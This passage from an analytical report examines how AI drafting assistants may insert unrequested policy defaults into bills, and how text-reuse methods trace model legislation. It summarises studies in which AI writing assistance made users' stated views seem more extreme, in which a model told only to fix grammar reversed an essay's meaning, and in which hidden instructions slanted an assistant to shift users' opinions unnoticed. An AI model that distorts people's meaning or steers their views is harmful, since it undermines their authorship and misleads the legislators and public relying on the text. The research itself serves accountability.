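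Comparing the tool's drafts with introduced bills creates other problems. Recent bills may contain AI-written text, which would hide a leaning by putting it on both sides of the comparison. Bills from before 2023 avoid this, but they reflect older ideas about privacy and enforcement. If most human-written bills contain a clause, a tool that always makes the most common choice will include it every time. The tool would then include the clause more often than human drafters do, even without a policy leaning toward it, though this could still make laws more alike, as Calo fears.

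The best baseline would probably come from giving legislative counsel the same instructions as the tool and comparing the first drafts. This is expensive, and lawyers in an overworked office may not volunteer. They might also answer a one-sentence request with questions, as Hussey did. The audit should record those questions as a result and give a tool credit for asking questions too, because asking lets the sponsor make the choice.

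## How much of a tool's draft survives human review

An audit might find that a drafting assistant usually gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, but that default changes the law only if the people who handle the draft keep it. The survival rate is the share of a tool's defaults that remain in the text after review, amendment and passage. The rate was four out of five for the provisions that ChatGPT added in Porto Alegre. Experiments cover many more texts, but their subjects were mostly volunteers writing about political questions, who changed very little of what the AI gave them. Legislatures have more readers with better training, though not all of them check policy.

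### How much people edit

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2026). Each of 1,501 British adults gave an opinion on three political propositions, first as a rating, then as a list of reasons, and then as a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

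The writers changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of their edits were minor. When asked to choose, they preferred the AI paragraph, including any edits they had made, to their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own did.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs. When writers used AI, readers rated their political stances 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, the writers 7.8 points more confident, and the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. These figures include the writers' edits and exclude cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so they describe text that people were willing to use. The effects were weaker but still present when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

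A bill has no tone of voice to exaggerate, so the 4.5 points have no direct equivalent in legislation. The editing figures are more relevant. People who agree with a text have no reason to change it, so a low edit rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But these writers let through something they disliked. When Röttger and colleagues asked them how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme, the average answer was 35 out of 100.

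Warning writers about the AI's effects did not help in a second experiment, with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. They edited no more often than writers who saw no warning, and they were about as likely to prefer the AI text.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to correct the model instead of the user, in a test with another 769 writers. They added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be a modest improvement or chance (p = 0.08).

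Reranking, a more elaborate method, worked better. The researchers used ratings from the main experiment to train two models. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other used a writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The drafting model then produced several candidates, and the system picked the one closest to the writer's predicted stance. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points. But writers now preferred the AI text in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without the correction, so a vendor competing for users would have little reason to offer reranking. The preference probably fell because the chosen paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and confident.

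Reranking would also be hard to apply to a discretionary provision because it requires a target. The writer's list of reasons supplied one, but a one-sentence request for a bill doesn't indicate how large a penalty the sponsor would want.

### When the instruction is only to fix the grammar

Even when a person writes a bill and a chatbot only tidies it, the chatbot may change its meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. Three models revised the same first drafts using the same comments. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning more than the students did, and in a more uniform direction.

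In one example, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A Claude model told to correct only the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, which reversed the comparison so that it no longer supported the conclusion. It also added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. Such changes are minor flaws in an essay, but in a bill, a reversed comparison or an added condition could decide who qualifies for a benefit.

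Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a chatbot was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. This seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues, whose writers came across as more extreme. The heavy users were a small group who had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. But the two results may also be compatible, because Röttger's models were given the writer's stance to express, while people in the other experiment could ask the chatbot for anything, including the argument itself. A model may strengthen a position it is given and hedge when it isn't given one. If drafting assistants do the same, they would state a sponsor's main policy more firmly than requested and add exceptions and compromises where the sponsor gave no instructions.

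### Assistants with a view of their own

Röttger's models were ordinary commercial ones, but other researchers have deliberately given the assistant an opinion to see how much of it ends up in people's writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had an assistant, based on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favour one side.

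People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good for society, and the critical version had a similar effect in the other direction. The average opinion in the text moved by half a standard deviation, and the writers' own views by about 0.2. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant.

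These writers took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote 63% without using any of its text. Most still failed to notice its slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the slant found the suggestions unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it. For legislation, this suggests that a drafting tool's default is least likely to be challenged when the sponsor agrees with it, and perhaps also when the sponsor has never thought about the matter.

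Newer experiments with more than 2,500 people covered more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants' views ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale, including those of people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer about possible mistakes did not prevent the shift in views.

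To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that a topic appeared in the finished text were 3.97 times as high if the assistant had made a suggestion on it. The odds that it appeared in the parts people had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Some of this link may run the other way, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, and Bhat and colleagues do not present it as strict proof of cause. The reanalysis uses the same data as the 2023 results, so it does not independently confirm them.

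In interviews, writers described reading a suggestion before they had finished thinking, then asking themselves whether they agreed with it rather than what they themselves thought. One had not considered misinformation or hate speech until they appeared in a suggestion. Writers often reworded what they accepted to sound like themselves, but they usually kept the framing. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". The writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete the text.

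These experiments probably overstate the influence of an ordinary product. The researchers made the assistants strongly one-sided, and suggestions that appear mid-sentence are harder to ignore than a draft in a chat window. But a legislator who receives a finished draft, like the participants in these experiments, judges someone else's answer before working out their own.

### From volunteers to legislatures

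Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake may check AI text more carefully. Their writers were paid to produce paragraphs on assigned subjects, text that would never be enforced, whereas a legislative aide writes for a member whose name will be on the bill.

Peer review offers some evidence about experts doing real work. An earlier analysis identified 21% of the reviews at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as written or heavily edited by AI. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews scored papers one point higher on average. They also put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at scale. The reviewers who used AI may have been more generous anyway, so AI may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the findings suggest that experts don't routinely remove a model's preferences.

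A bill also has more readers than a peer review, which is why Ryan Calo thinks there are many chances to catch a bad clause. Extra readers help more when they look for different things. Suppose five people read a bill and each has a 20% chance of questioning a particular default. If their chances are independent, the default gets past all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If all five check for the same kind of legal error, and the default isn't one, the extra readers add almost nothing.

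Committees, opponents and lobbyists do read for substance. According to Burke, members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 defence bill with the House Rules Committee after the Armed Services Committee had already approved it by 57 votes to 1. But this was one of the most important bills of the year, and people tend to write amendments about things they care about, such as a new weapons programme. They may have no strong view on the deadline for a report on that programme.

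Small clauses and clauses that don't hurt any group with lobbyists are therefore more likely to survive. This could make the enacted laws favour one side even if the tool's drafts did not. For example, a drafting assistant might add a private right to sue to half its privacy bills and a long period for fixing violations to the other half, so that its drafts favour neither residents nor companies overall. Company lobbyists would work hard to remove the right to sue. Consumer groups might object to the long period, but they probably have fewer people reading bills. The enacted laws would then favour companies, and an investigator who saw only those laws could wrongly blame the tool.

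### What legislative counsel change

The lawyers who redraft a bill most thoroughly are supposed to leave its policy alone. The Alabama Legislature's *Drafting Style Manual* says the most important principle of drafting is that the finished bill accurately accomplishes what its author intended. It also tells drafters to prefer plain words to legalese and includes a section on replacing improper phrases. Burke describes his office's mission as helping the House to produce "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies". Advice to bill writers in the California Globe says that the state's legislative counsel have no opinion on the writers' policy goals.

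Nonpartisan legislative counsel leave policy choices to the sponsor, as they should. A lawyer who changed a 60-day period to 30 days because 30 seemed fairer would be making policy without having been elected. But this means that when a drafting tool adds a default that nobody requested, if it is lawful and clear, it looks the same to counsel as the sponsor's deliberate choice.

Reviewers defer much less to a draft's wording. California's rules require every bill and amendment to be in "Legislative Counsel form" before either chamber will accept it, according to another California Globe article. The article adds that three drafters might produce three slightly different versions of one bill. AI drafts are likely to need more rewriting than most. One lawmaker told MLex that generative AI struggles to amend existing legal texts, and many bills consist largely of such amendments. Ari Hershowitz,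 a lawyer and technologist quoted by The Next Web, warns about incorrect references to statutes, which he compares to software bugs. Legislative counsel have to correct these errors, and may replace the tool's original sentence when they do.

Form and policy overlap. The choice between a tax credit and a grant is substantive, and Porto Alegre's drafting section struck out a whole provision. A third California Globe article describes how legislative counsel also ask the sponsor questions when instructions are incomplete. Burke says his office would like to hold more collaborative drafting sessions but has too little time. In these sessions, its lawyers teach staff to judge whether a bill does what the member wants. These questions and sessions are probably the best chance of exposing a tool's default choices.

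The value of a lawyer's questions to a bill's sponsor depends on their wording. Asking "How long should companies have to fix a violation?" makes the sponsor choose, while asking "Is 60 days all right?" encourages the sponsor to agree. A lawyer who already has a complete draft is more likely to ask the second question, or neither. A drafting file published by the Wisconsin Legislature contains a form on which the person who requested the bill is asked to check each part carefully, proofread every word and sign. This puts the requester in much the same position as Röttger's writers, approving a text that somebody else has written.

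Files like this one could help measure the survival rate. When a requester supplied a draft, a researcher could count how many of its discretionary provisions remained after the lawyers finished, and measure separately how much of the wording remained. For comparison, older files would show how legislative counsel treated lobbyists' drafts before chatbots existed.

### One clause, before and after

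Suppose a sponsor requests the data broker bill from the audit example and says nothing about enforcement. The tool's draft, also invented, includes:

> The Attorney General shall give a data broker written notice of any alleged violation of this Act and 60 days to remedy it. The Attorney General may not bring a civil action if the data broker remedies the violation within that period.

A competent legislative lawyer might turn this into:

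> The attorney general may bring a civil action under this section only if the data broker fails to cure a violation within 60 days after receiving written notice of it from the attorney general.

The second version is about half as long and better by every standard in a drafting manual. It shares no run of more than three words with the first, and it drops the phrase about a fair and balanced approach, which might have made a reader suspect a chatbot. But it changes almost nothing for the data broker. The new text keeps a provision the sponsor never asked for, which lets the broker ignore a deletion request, wait for a letter from the attorney general, and avoid a lawsuit by complying within 60 days.

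A tool's style and its policy choices can survive review at very different rates. If reviewers reword a clause but keep the tool's 60-day period, a search of the enacted text for the original wording or for chatbot-like prose would find nothing. An investigator would have to examine the choice of 60 days, which is harder because human drafters also write 60-day periods.

A chatbot's prose may well last longer in a bill's findings than in the clauses that create duties and penalties. Findings often open a bill and set out the facts and reasons behind it, and the California Globe advises writing them yourself instead of leaving them to legislative counsel. An investigator who detects machine writing in the findings learns something about how the sponsor's office works, but the sponsor may still have chosen every provision that follows.

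Bills on the US House's "formatting only" track are an exception, because a tool's wording and its defaults could both reach the floor intact. Those bills would be a good place for an investigator to start, if the investigator could identify them.

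## How text-reuse methods trace model legislation

State legislators have introduced thousands of lobbyists' model bills almost word for word. Political scientists, programmers and journalists have traced many of them by searching for text reuse, which means the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. A search for the original wording can miss a clause written by an AI drafting assistant if a legislative lawyer has thoroughly reworded it.

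Several of these searches use the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 to match genetic sequences. This local alignment method finds the best-matching stretch of two texts while tolerating small differences. The main alternative, cosine similarity, is much faster, but it compares whole documents by how often each word appears and ignores word order. The Data Science for Social Good Fellowship's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which describes one of the search tools, gives the example of a lobbyist who writes one page of a 900-page bill. Local alignment would readily find that page, which cosine similarity would struggle to detect.

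### Aligning two passages

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the Smith-Waterman algorithm with bills from Alaska and North Carolina. In the Alaska bill, a part of state law "is amended by adding new sections to read: article 6". In the North Carolina bill, it "is amended by adding a new article to read: article 80". Both continue with "compact for a balanced budget". A search for identical text would find only fragments, because North Carolina's version has an extra "a", a different noun and a different number. Smith-Waterman joins the fragments if the matching words outweigh the differences.

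It does this by filling in a table with one row for each word of the first text and one column for each word of the second. Each cell holds the score of the best alignment that ends at those two words:

M(i, j) = max { 0, M(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), M(i−1, j) + g, M(i, j−1) + g }

Here s(i, j) is a reward if the two words are the same and a penalty if they differ, and g is the penalty for a gap, or skipped word, in one of the texts. The four options are to start a new alignment, pair the two words, skip a word in the first text, or skip a word in the second. The zero makes the alignment local, because an unrelated passage earlier in the bill cannot reduce the score of a later match.

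Linder and colleagues awarded 3 points for a match and deducted 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap. This table applies those values to the middle of the two passages, with Alaska's words down the side and North Carolina's along the top. Bold cells mark the best alignment.

| | by | adding | a | new | article | to | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| adding | 0 | **6** | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
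| new | 0 | 3 | 4 | **6** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| sections | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | **4** | 1 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **7** | 4 |
| read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **10** |

The score rises to 6 with "by adding", drops to 3 when the algorithm skips North Carolina's "a", and returns to 6 at "new". Pairing "sections" with "article" lowers it by 2 points, and "to read" raises it to 10. The program recovers the matching text by starting from the highest-scoring cell in the table and working back until it reaches a zero.

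The two full passages score 32. Thirteen matching words add 39 points, and one gap and two mismatches subtract 7. The phrase "compact for a balanced budget" alone would score only 15, so the algorithm selects the longer, imperfect match.

### From two passages to half a million bills

Aligning two bills of 1,200 words each means filling in a table of 1.44 million cells, and 500,000 bills make about 125 billion pairs. Comparing them all could take thousands of years, according to the Data Science for Social Good Fellowship. Each project has therefore used a quicker search to find likely pairs and aligned only those.

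Text-reuse projects have made different choices because they had different aims. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used alignment to find the origins of the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare). The Legislative Influence Detector searched state bills for text from lobbyists and from other states. Linder and colleagues wanted a general measure of how similar any two states' bills are.

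| | Wilkerson and colleagues | Legislative Influence Detector | Linder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 119,704 sections of bills in Congress, 2009–10 | Over 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model bills | About 500,000 state bills, 2008–15 |
| Pairs to align | Those sharing at least five ten-word strings | The 100 documents most similar to each one searched | The 500 bills most similar to each bill |
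| Unit | Characters | Words | Words |
| Match, mismatch, gap | 2, −1, −5 (plus −0.5 per character) | 2, −1, −1 | 3, −2, −3 (less for continuing a gap) |
| Suggested cut-off | 1,046 | 100 | 50 or more, for close matches |

A search for model legislation compares each bill with a reference library of possible source texts. The Detector's library held only models that somebody had published, leaked or found. If a lobbyist's draft is not in the library, no alignment method can match a bill to it, though the bill may still match another state's bill copied from the same draft.

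To narrow the candidates, Wilkerson and colleagues kept a pair of sections only if they shared at least five ten-word strings, which a single run of 14 identical words can supply. They also ignored strings that appeared more than 100 times. The rule cut 7.2 billion possible pairs to 1.6 million, which took a couple of hours to process. Linder and colleagues considered it too strict for 50 legislatures with different drafting habits, because a change of state name or format can break an exact string. They used a search engine to pick each bill's 25 most distinctive five-word strings and rank the other bills against them. Raising the number of candidates per bill from 500 to 1,000 made no difference, because no bill had 500 others with even a modest alignment score.

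Linder and colleagues obtained about 225 million alignments of bill text, most of them trivial. The median score was 18, equivalent to six matching words in a row. About 1.3 million scored over 100 and about 43,000 over 1,000. Both Linder and colleagues and Wilkerson and colleagues subtracted fewer points for continuing a gap than for starting one, because someone who edits a bill often inserts several words at once. Under Wilkerson and colleagues' scoring, one 20-character insertion lowers the score by 15 points, compared with 110 points for 20 separate one-character insertions.

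Boilerplate is standard legal wording that recurs in many bills, whatever their policy. Eight of the 13 matching words in the balanced budget example are boilerplate, including "is amended by adding". Two of the projects removed boilerplate in different ways.

In a study by Wilkerson, Stramp and their colleagues, three readers sorted 3,400 alignments into categories such as "clear policy idea match", "boilerplate" and "junk". Only about 16% contained a shared policy idea, which Wilkerson and colleagues define narrowly as a provision giving someone a legal power or duty. A classifier trained on these labels identified boilerplate correctly 86% of the time.

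Linder and colleagues avoided hand-labelling by assuming that wording common to many alignments is probably boilerplate. They compared each alignment with 1,000 others, chosen at random, and reduced its score according to the average similarity:

S\* = S × [1 − (1/1000) × Σ cos(v, vᵢ)]

S is the original score, v is the vector of word counts in the alignment, and vᵢ is the corresponding vector for the i-th of the 1,000 other alignments. The cosine similarity, cos(v, vᵢ), is the dot product v · vᵢ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. If two alignments both score 32 but have average similarities to the others of 0.6 and 0.2, their adjusted scores are 12.8 and 25.6, respectively.

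The correction used by Linder and colleagues takes little work and treats boilerplate as a matter of degree. But it probably also lowers the score of a long passage of real policy, because such a passage contains many instances of "the" and "of". They do not claim that their correction is better than the classifier.

The Detector's cut-off of 100 requires at least 50 matching words. Wilkerson and colleagues' cut-off of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 90 words. Their cut-off caught 97% of the alignments that the readers had judged to be shared policy ideas, but 35% of the alignments it flagged were not shared policy ideas. Most of these errors were boilerplate that the classifier had missed, so Wilkerson and colleagues labelled another 2,000 alignments to improve the classifier.

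A similarity threshold that works for one kind of bill can fail for another. Members of Congress introduce hundreds of bills to suspend import duties, and two of these may differ only in the thickness of a textile fibre. They would score as near-perfect copies even though they cover different products.

A person still has to check what the differences between matched texts mean. A 2009 Senate bill required employers to "make reasonable efforts to provide" a private place for employees to express breast milk. The Affordable Care Act contains nearly the same clause without the words about reasonable efforts, so employers must provide the place, not just try to. The algorithm registers this change only as a gap in a strong match, though it is probably the most important difference between the two texts for an employer.

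### What the method found in the Affordable Care Act

The Senate created the Act by taking a six-page House bill about mortgage subsidies for members of the armed forces and replacing its contents with 906 pages on health care. The bill's earlier stages therefore can't be used to trace where the health provisions came from.

Wilkerson and colleagues matched 312 of the Act's 432 substantive sections to sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. About a quarter of the 204 had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act. The provisions on nursing homes, for example, matched a bill from Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had worked on the subject since the 1990s.

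The Congressional Research Service listed 13 related bills, but five were not sources of the Act's policy ideas, including two about mortgages. Text reuse did better than the official list and found connections that a researcher would be unlikely to find by reading.

### How far to trust a score

Linder and colleagues tested their scores on 1,000 bills from 34 subject tables published by the nonpartisan National Conference of State Legislatures. They counted two bills from different states as similar if both appeared in the same table. About 6% of the roughly 490,000 pairs met this criterion.

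Precision and recall measure how well a threshold works on such a test. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are similar, and recall is the share of similar pairs that the method flags. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect method.

| Method | Area under the curve |
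|---|---|
| Smith-Waterman alignment | 0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 |
| Chance | 0.06 |

Alignment beat cosine similarity by a small but statistically significant margin. Alignment's overall figure is low because recall was close to zero at any threshold with good precision. Two bills that scored above about 100, which requires at least 34 matching words, were very likely to be in the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored far lower.

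Two legislators can write bills on the same subject without copying from each other or anyone else, and the test counts those pairs as misses even though there was no reuse to find. The 0.17 therefore measures how well shared wording predicts a shared subject, and alignment may be considerably better at finding actual copying. Either way, an investigator can trust a high score much more than the absence of one.

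Linder and colleagues also found that high scores were more common when two sponsors had similar politics. Among pairs of bills with Republican sponsors, 0.66% scored over 100, compared with 0.43% of pairs with Democratic sponsors. Linder and colleagues suggest that Republican legislators respond to a more uniform national agenda, while Democrats represent a looser coalition of local interests. The same pattern could also arise if conservative groups supplied model bills more actively.

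### Counting copied bills

USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic spent two years on the best-known search for model legislation, in partnership with the Center for Public Integrity. The two newspapers compared nearly 1 million bills, almost all introduced between 2010 and October 2018, with more than 2,100 model bills. A dozen statehouse reporters had collected the model bills from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews.

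The newspapers' method, described in a separate article by the Center for Public Integrity, was simpler than Smith-Waterman. The program compared a bill with a model only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns", and a string of at least six words. It reduced words to their roots, so "walked" matched "walking". It then scored each pair out of 100, based on the longest string they shared, how many shared strings had at least five words, and how many had at least ten.

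The newspapers reported only bills that scored 80 or more. They found over 10,000, of which more than 2,100 became law. They estimated that another 10,000 or so below the cut-off were probably copies too, but with less of the model bill's text. A lower threshold could have roughly doubled the count, but the strict one was sensible because the newspapers were about to name the sponsors. Joe Walsh, a data scientist who worked on the Legislative Influence Detector, praised the scoring as easy to explain.

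In the Center for Public Integrity's account, the biggest source of models was the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan organisation that advises states on policy, with more than 4,300 bills. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative legislators and corporations, came second with nearly 2,900, of which more than 600 became law. These rankings depend partly on which models are in the library, since an organisation that keeps its models private will appear to have no influence.

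Estimates of ALEC's output vary a lot. The newspapers' figure works out to about 330 bills a year. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, 2015) found 10,370 bills derived from ALEC's proposals between 1995 and 2013, or about 550 a year. *Whose Bills?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2016) reports that ALEC claims 800 to 1,000 a year.

The counts use different periods, libraries and definitions. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin had nearly 1,000 leaked proposals and trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples to recognise bills that shared a proposal's wording or underlying concepts. The newspapers' method would miss a bill that took only the concepts. ALEC also has an interest in appearing influential to the companies that fund it. The three counts of *enacted* bills are much closer, at roughly 70, 80 and 100 a year.

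### Reconstructing a model nobody has seen

*Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, 2016) presents LobbyBack, a system that attempts to reconstruct unpublished model bills. If an interest group gives the same draft to legislators in several states, the wording that their bills share should resemble the draft.

LobbyBack first links bills that share distinctive strings of four to eight words and divides the resulting network into clusters. It keeps only the earliest bill from each state, so a bill reintroduced every year doesn't count several times. Within each cluster, it groups similar sentences and aligns them word by word. If more than half of the sentences have the same word at a given position, LobbyBack uses that word. Otherwise, it lists the alternatives.

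Suppose five states have nearly the same privacy bill. If three give companies 60 days to fix a violation and the other two give 45 and 30, the reconstruction will use 60 days. If two give 60, two give 45 and one gives 30, it will list all three numbers. The list is useful because it identifies a discretionary provision on which the states differed.

Burgess and colleagues tested LobbyBack on 122 real model bills by checking how many of the sentences it produced closely matched the originals. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.6, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. These were favourable cases because the researchers, who started with 1,846 model bills and found related clusters for 360, kept only those where states had reused more than half of the sentences.

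The exact wording was harder to recover. Turning a reconstructed sentence into the original took an average of 24.4 word changes for clusters of two or more bills, and 17.2 for clusters of eight or more. Legal sentences are long, but even 17.2 changes could easily include a condition or exception. LobbyBack is therefore more reliable for detecting that a common source may exist than for determining what it said.

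When Burgess and colleagues ran the system on 571,000 state documents, they found 4,446 clusters. A cluster can form without hidden lobbying, because states also copy one another, and a new federal law can lead many of them to amend their statutes in the same way at about the same time.

### Which text came first?

A long match between two distinctive passages is strong evidence of a common origin, but it does not show who copied whom. Florida had a "stand your ground" law, which expands the right to use deadly force in self-defence, before ALEC had a model for one. According to the Center for Public Integrity, ALEC based its model on Florida's law and then promoted the idea elsewhere. An investigator who matched the two texts without checking their dates could easily conclude that ALEC had written Florida's law.

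Dates can rule out later bills as sources without showing which earlier text was copied. The Legislative Influence Detector found that a 2015 Wisconsin bill to ban most abortions after the 19th week was almost identical to a 2012 Louisiana bill. One of the few differences was a spelling mistake, "neurodeveolopmental". But the University of Chicago Magazine's *Data match* reports that the Wisconsin bill was also nearly identical to a well-known Texas bill and to 72 others in 41 legislatures. Wisconsin's drafters could have copied any of the earlier bills, or a document that all of them shared.

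Wilkerson and colleagues found the Affordable Care Act easier to trace than most laws. Its health provisions entered the mortgage bill all at once, so the researchers could restrict the search to bills introduced before that date. Most laws circulate for months in earlier versions, which other members can copy. Across the whole Congress, about 44,000 alignments exceeded the threshold. Only 3,860 remained when the researchers limited the comparison to the first versions of bills introduced before the law's enactment. Removing boilerplate and problem subjects such as import duties left 2,474. In some of these, an early version of the future law could still have been the source.

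A match also does not show how the text reached the sponsor. USA TODAY interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 did not know where the text came from or said they had written at least part of it. Five insisted the bill was entirely their own work. Some may have been hiding the truth, but others may not have known it. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office said its staff frequently copy from model legislation, so a legislator there could receive an interest group's wording from legislative counsel.

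### From a match to influence

An interest group has influenced a law if the law would have been different, or would not have passed, without the group's involvement. A textual match is poor evidence of influence because legislators choose which model bills to use. A bill would receive the same alignment score whether its sponsor already wanted to cut regulation and took ALEC's text to save time, or had no interest in the subject until a lobbyist supplied a finished bill.

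Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, examined whether states were copying from interest groups or from each other. They collected state laws on self-defence and on insurance coverage for abortion, and used cosine similarity to link each law to the earlier law or model bill it most resembled. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model bill. On both subjects, the interest group's model bill was the most central text in the network.

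Jansa and Garrett conclude that legislators tended to seek out the models instead of other states' laws. The network is good evidence that the models were an important source of wording, but weaker evidence about what legislators sought out, because a state can closely reproduce a model by copying a neighbour's law. Jansa and Garrett also chose two subjects on which groups were known to have promoted models. Jansa and other political scientists later examined 12 issues and found that state laws resembled each other more when a model was available. This supports the idea that models affect wording, though interest groups may also write models for policies already popular in many states.

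Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin examined which legislatures use ALEC's model bills. Bills derived from these models were more likely to appear and pass in legislatures with few staff, short sessions and part-time members. This fits the argument in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that legislators rely on business groups when they lack the time and resources to write policy themselves, especially if they already sympathise with business.

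Jansa and Garrett report, however, that when the political scientist Mary Kroeger studied individual legislators, she found that those with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both results could be true if the most active members of poorly staffed legislatures do most of the copying, but together they make it less convincing that copying is simply the work of overworked novices.

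A rough comparison using Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's totals gives no sign that ALEC's text made a bill more likely to pass. About 15% of the ALEC-derived bills became law (1,573 of 10,370). Those bills made up about 0.8% of all introduced bills and 0.7% of all enacted ones, which implies that around 17% of bills in general became law. Because the percentages are rounded, there may be no real difference. The comparison doesn't rule out influence, since many of the bills might never have been introduced without ALEC, and ALEC may have chosen difficult causes.

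Case studies can give a better idea of what would have happened without the model bills. Hertel-Fernandez describes Gene Whisnant, an Oregon legislator whose only staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week during the session. Whisnant introduced ALEC's model bills on state budgeting, and several provisions became law. With so little help, he might not have been able to write them himself. But he had joined ALEC by choice and was proud of his membership, so he may have wanted similar reforms anyway.

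The influence of model bills is harder to isolate in the case of the energy company Enron. Enron helped ALEC write model bills on electricity deregulation, and 24 states adopted some form of deregulation between 1997 and 2000. But it also had its own lobbyists across the states and help from George W. Bush, then governor of Texas. Even if all of those laws had matched the model perfectly, the text alone could not separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the campaign. Dissent's *States For Sale*, a review of a book on corporate lobbying, makes the related criticism that the book is too quick to treat any bill that helps business as the product of lobbying.

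Sometimes a participant supplies the missing evidence. Joe Haveman, a Republican state senator in Michigan, sponsored a law to protect the packaging company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims. He told USA TODAY that the bill had nothing to do with any passion of his, and that a lobbyist had approached him as part of a campaign in all 50 states. This is much better evidence of influence than matching text because it suggests he would not have introduced the bill without the lobbyist, though another Michigan legislator might have.

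A model bill can also influence policy without becoming law. In 2017, the office of Wisconsin's Assembly speaker, Robin Vos, emailed the legislature's drafting staff a campus free speech bill by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked for it to be "drafted as stated". The bill failed, but Wisconsin's universities adopted new rules that incorporated its ideas, an influence that a count of copied laws would miss.

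## Applying text-reuse methods to machine-drafted bills

Investigators who search for model legislation assume that a source document exists, that they can collect it, that its wording reaches the bill, and that the wording points to one author. A lobbyist's draft often meets all four assumptions, but text from a drafting assistant meets some only partly and rarely points to one author. Several existing methods might help, but researchers have mostly tested them on tweets, public comments and scientific papers, and apparently nobody has tried them on machine-drafted bills.

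### What changes when a machine writes the draft

ALEC can send the same file to legislators in 30 states. A chatbot writes a new text for every request, so two offices that ask for a data broker bill will probably get different drafts. Each bill then comes from a draft that no other office has, but the drafts share patterns typical of the tool's writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, reports that individual models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models give similar answers, sometimes with long stretches of identical wording.

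The office's own draft is usually hard to obtain because it may exist only in a staffer's chat history. Even if a copy goes into the bill's drafting file, more than half of the states keep those files confidential, according to a policy specialist cited by the Center for Public Integrity. But anyone with access to the same tool can generate more drafts, which they could never get from a secretive lobbyist.

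A staffer can now also ask a chatbot to rephrase a whole bill in seconds, and word matching detects very little machine-paraphrased text. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, had three language models paraphrase paragraphs from scientific papers and inserted the results into other papers. A program that looks for overlapping strings of words found only 8% of the copied text.

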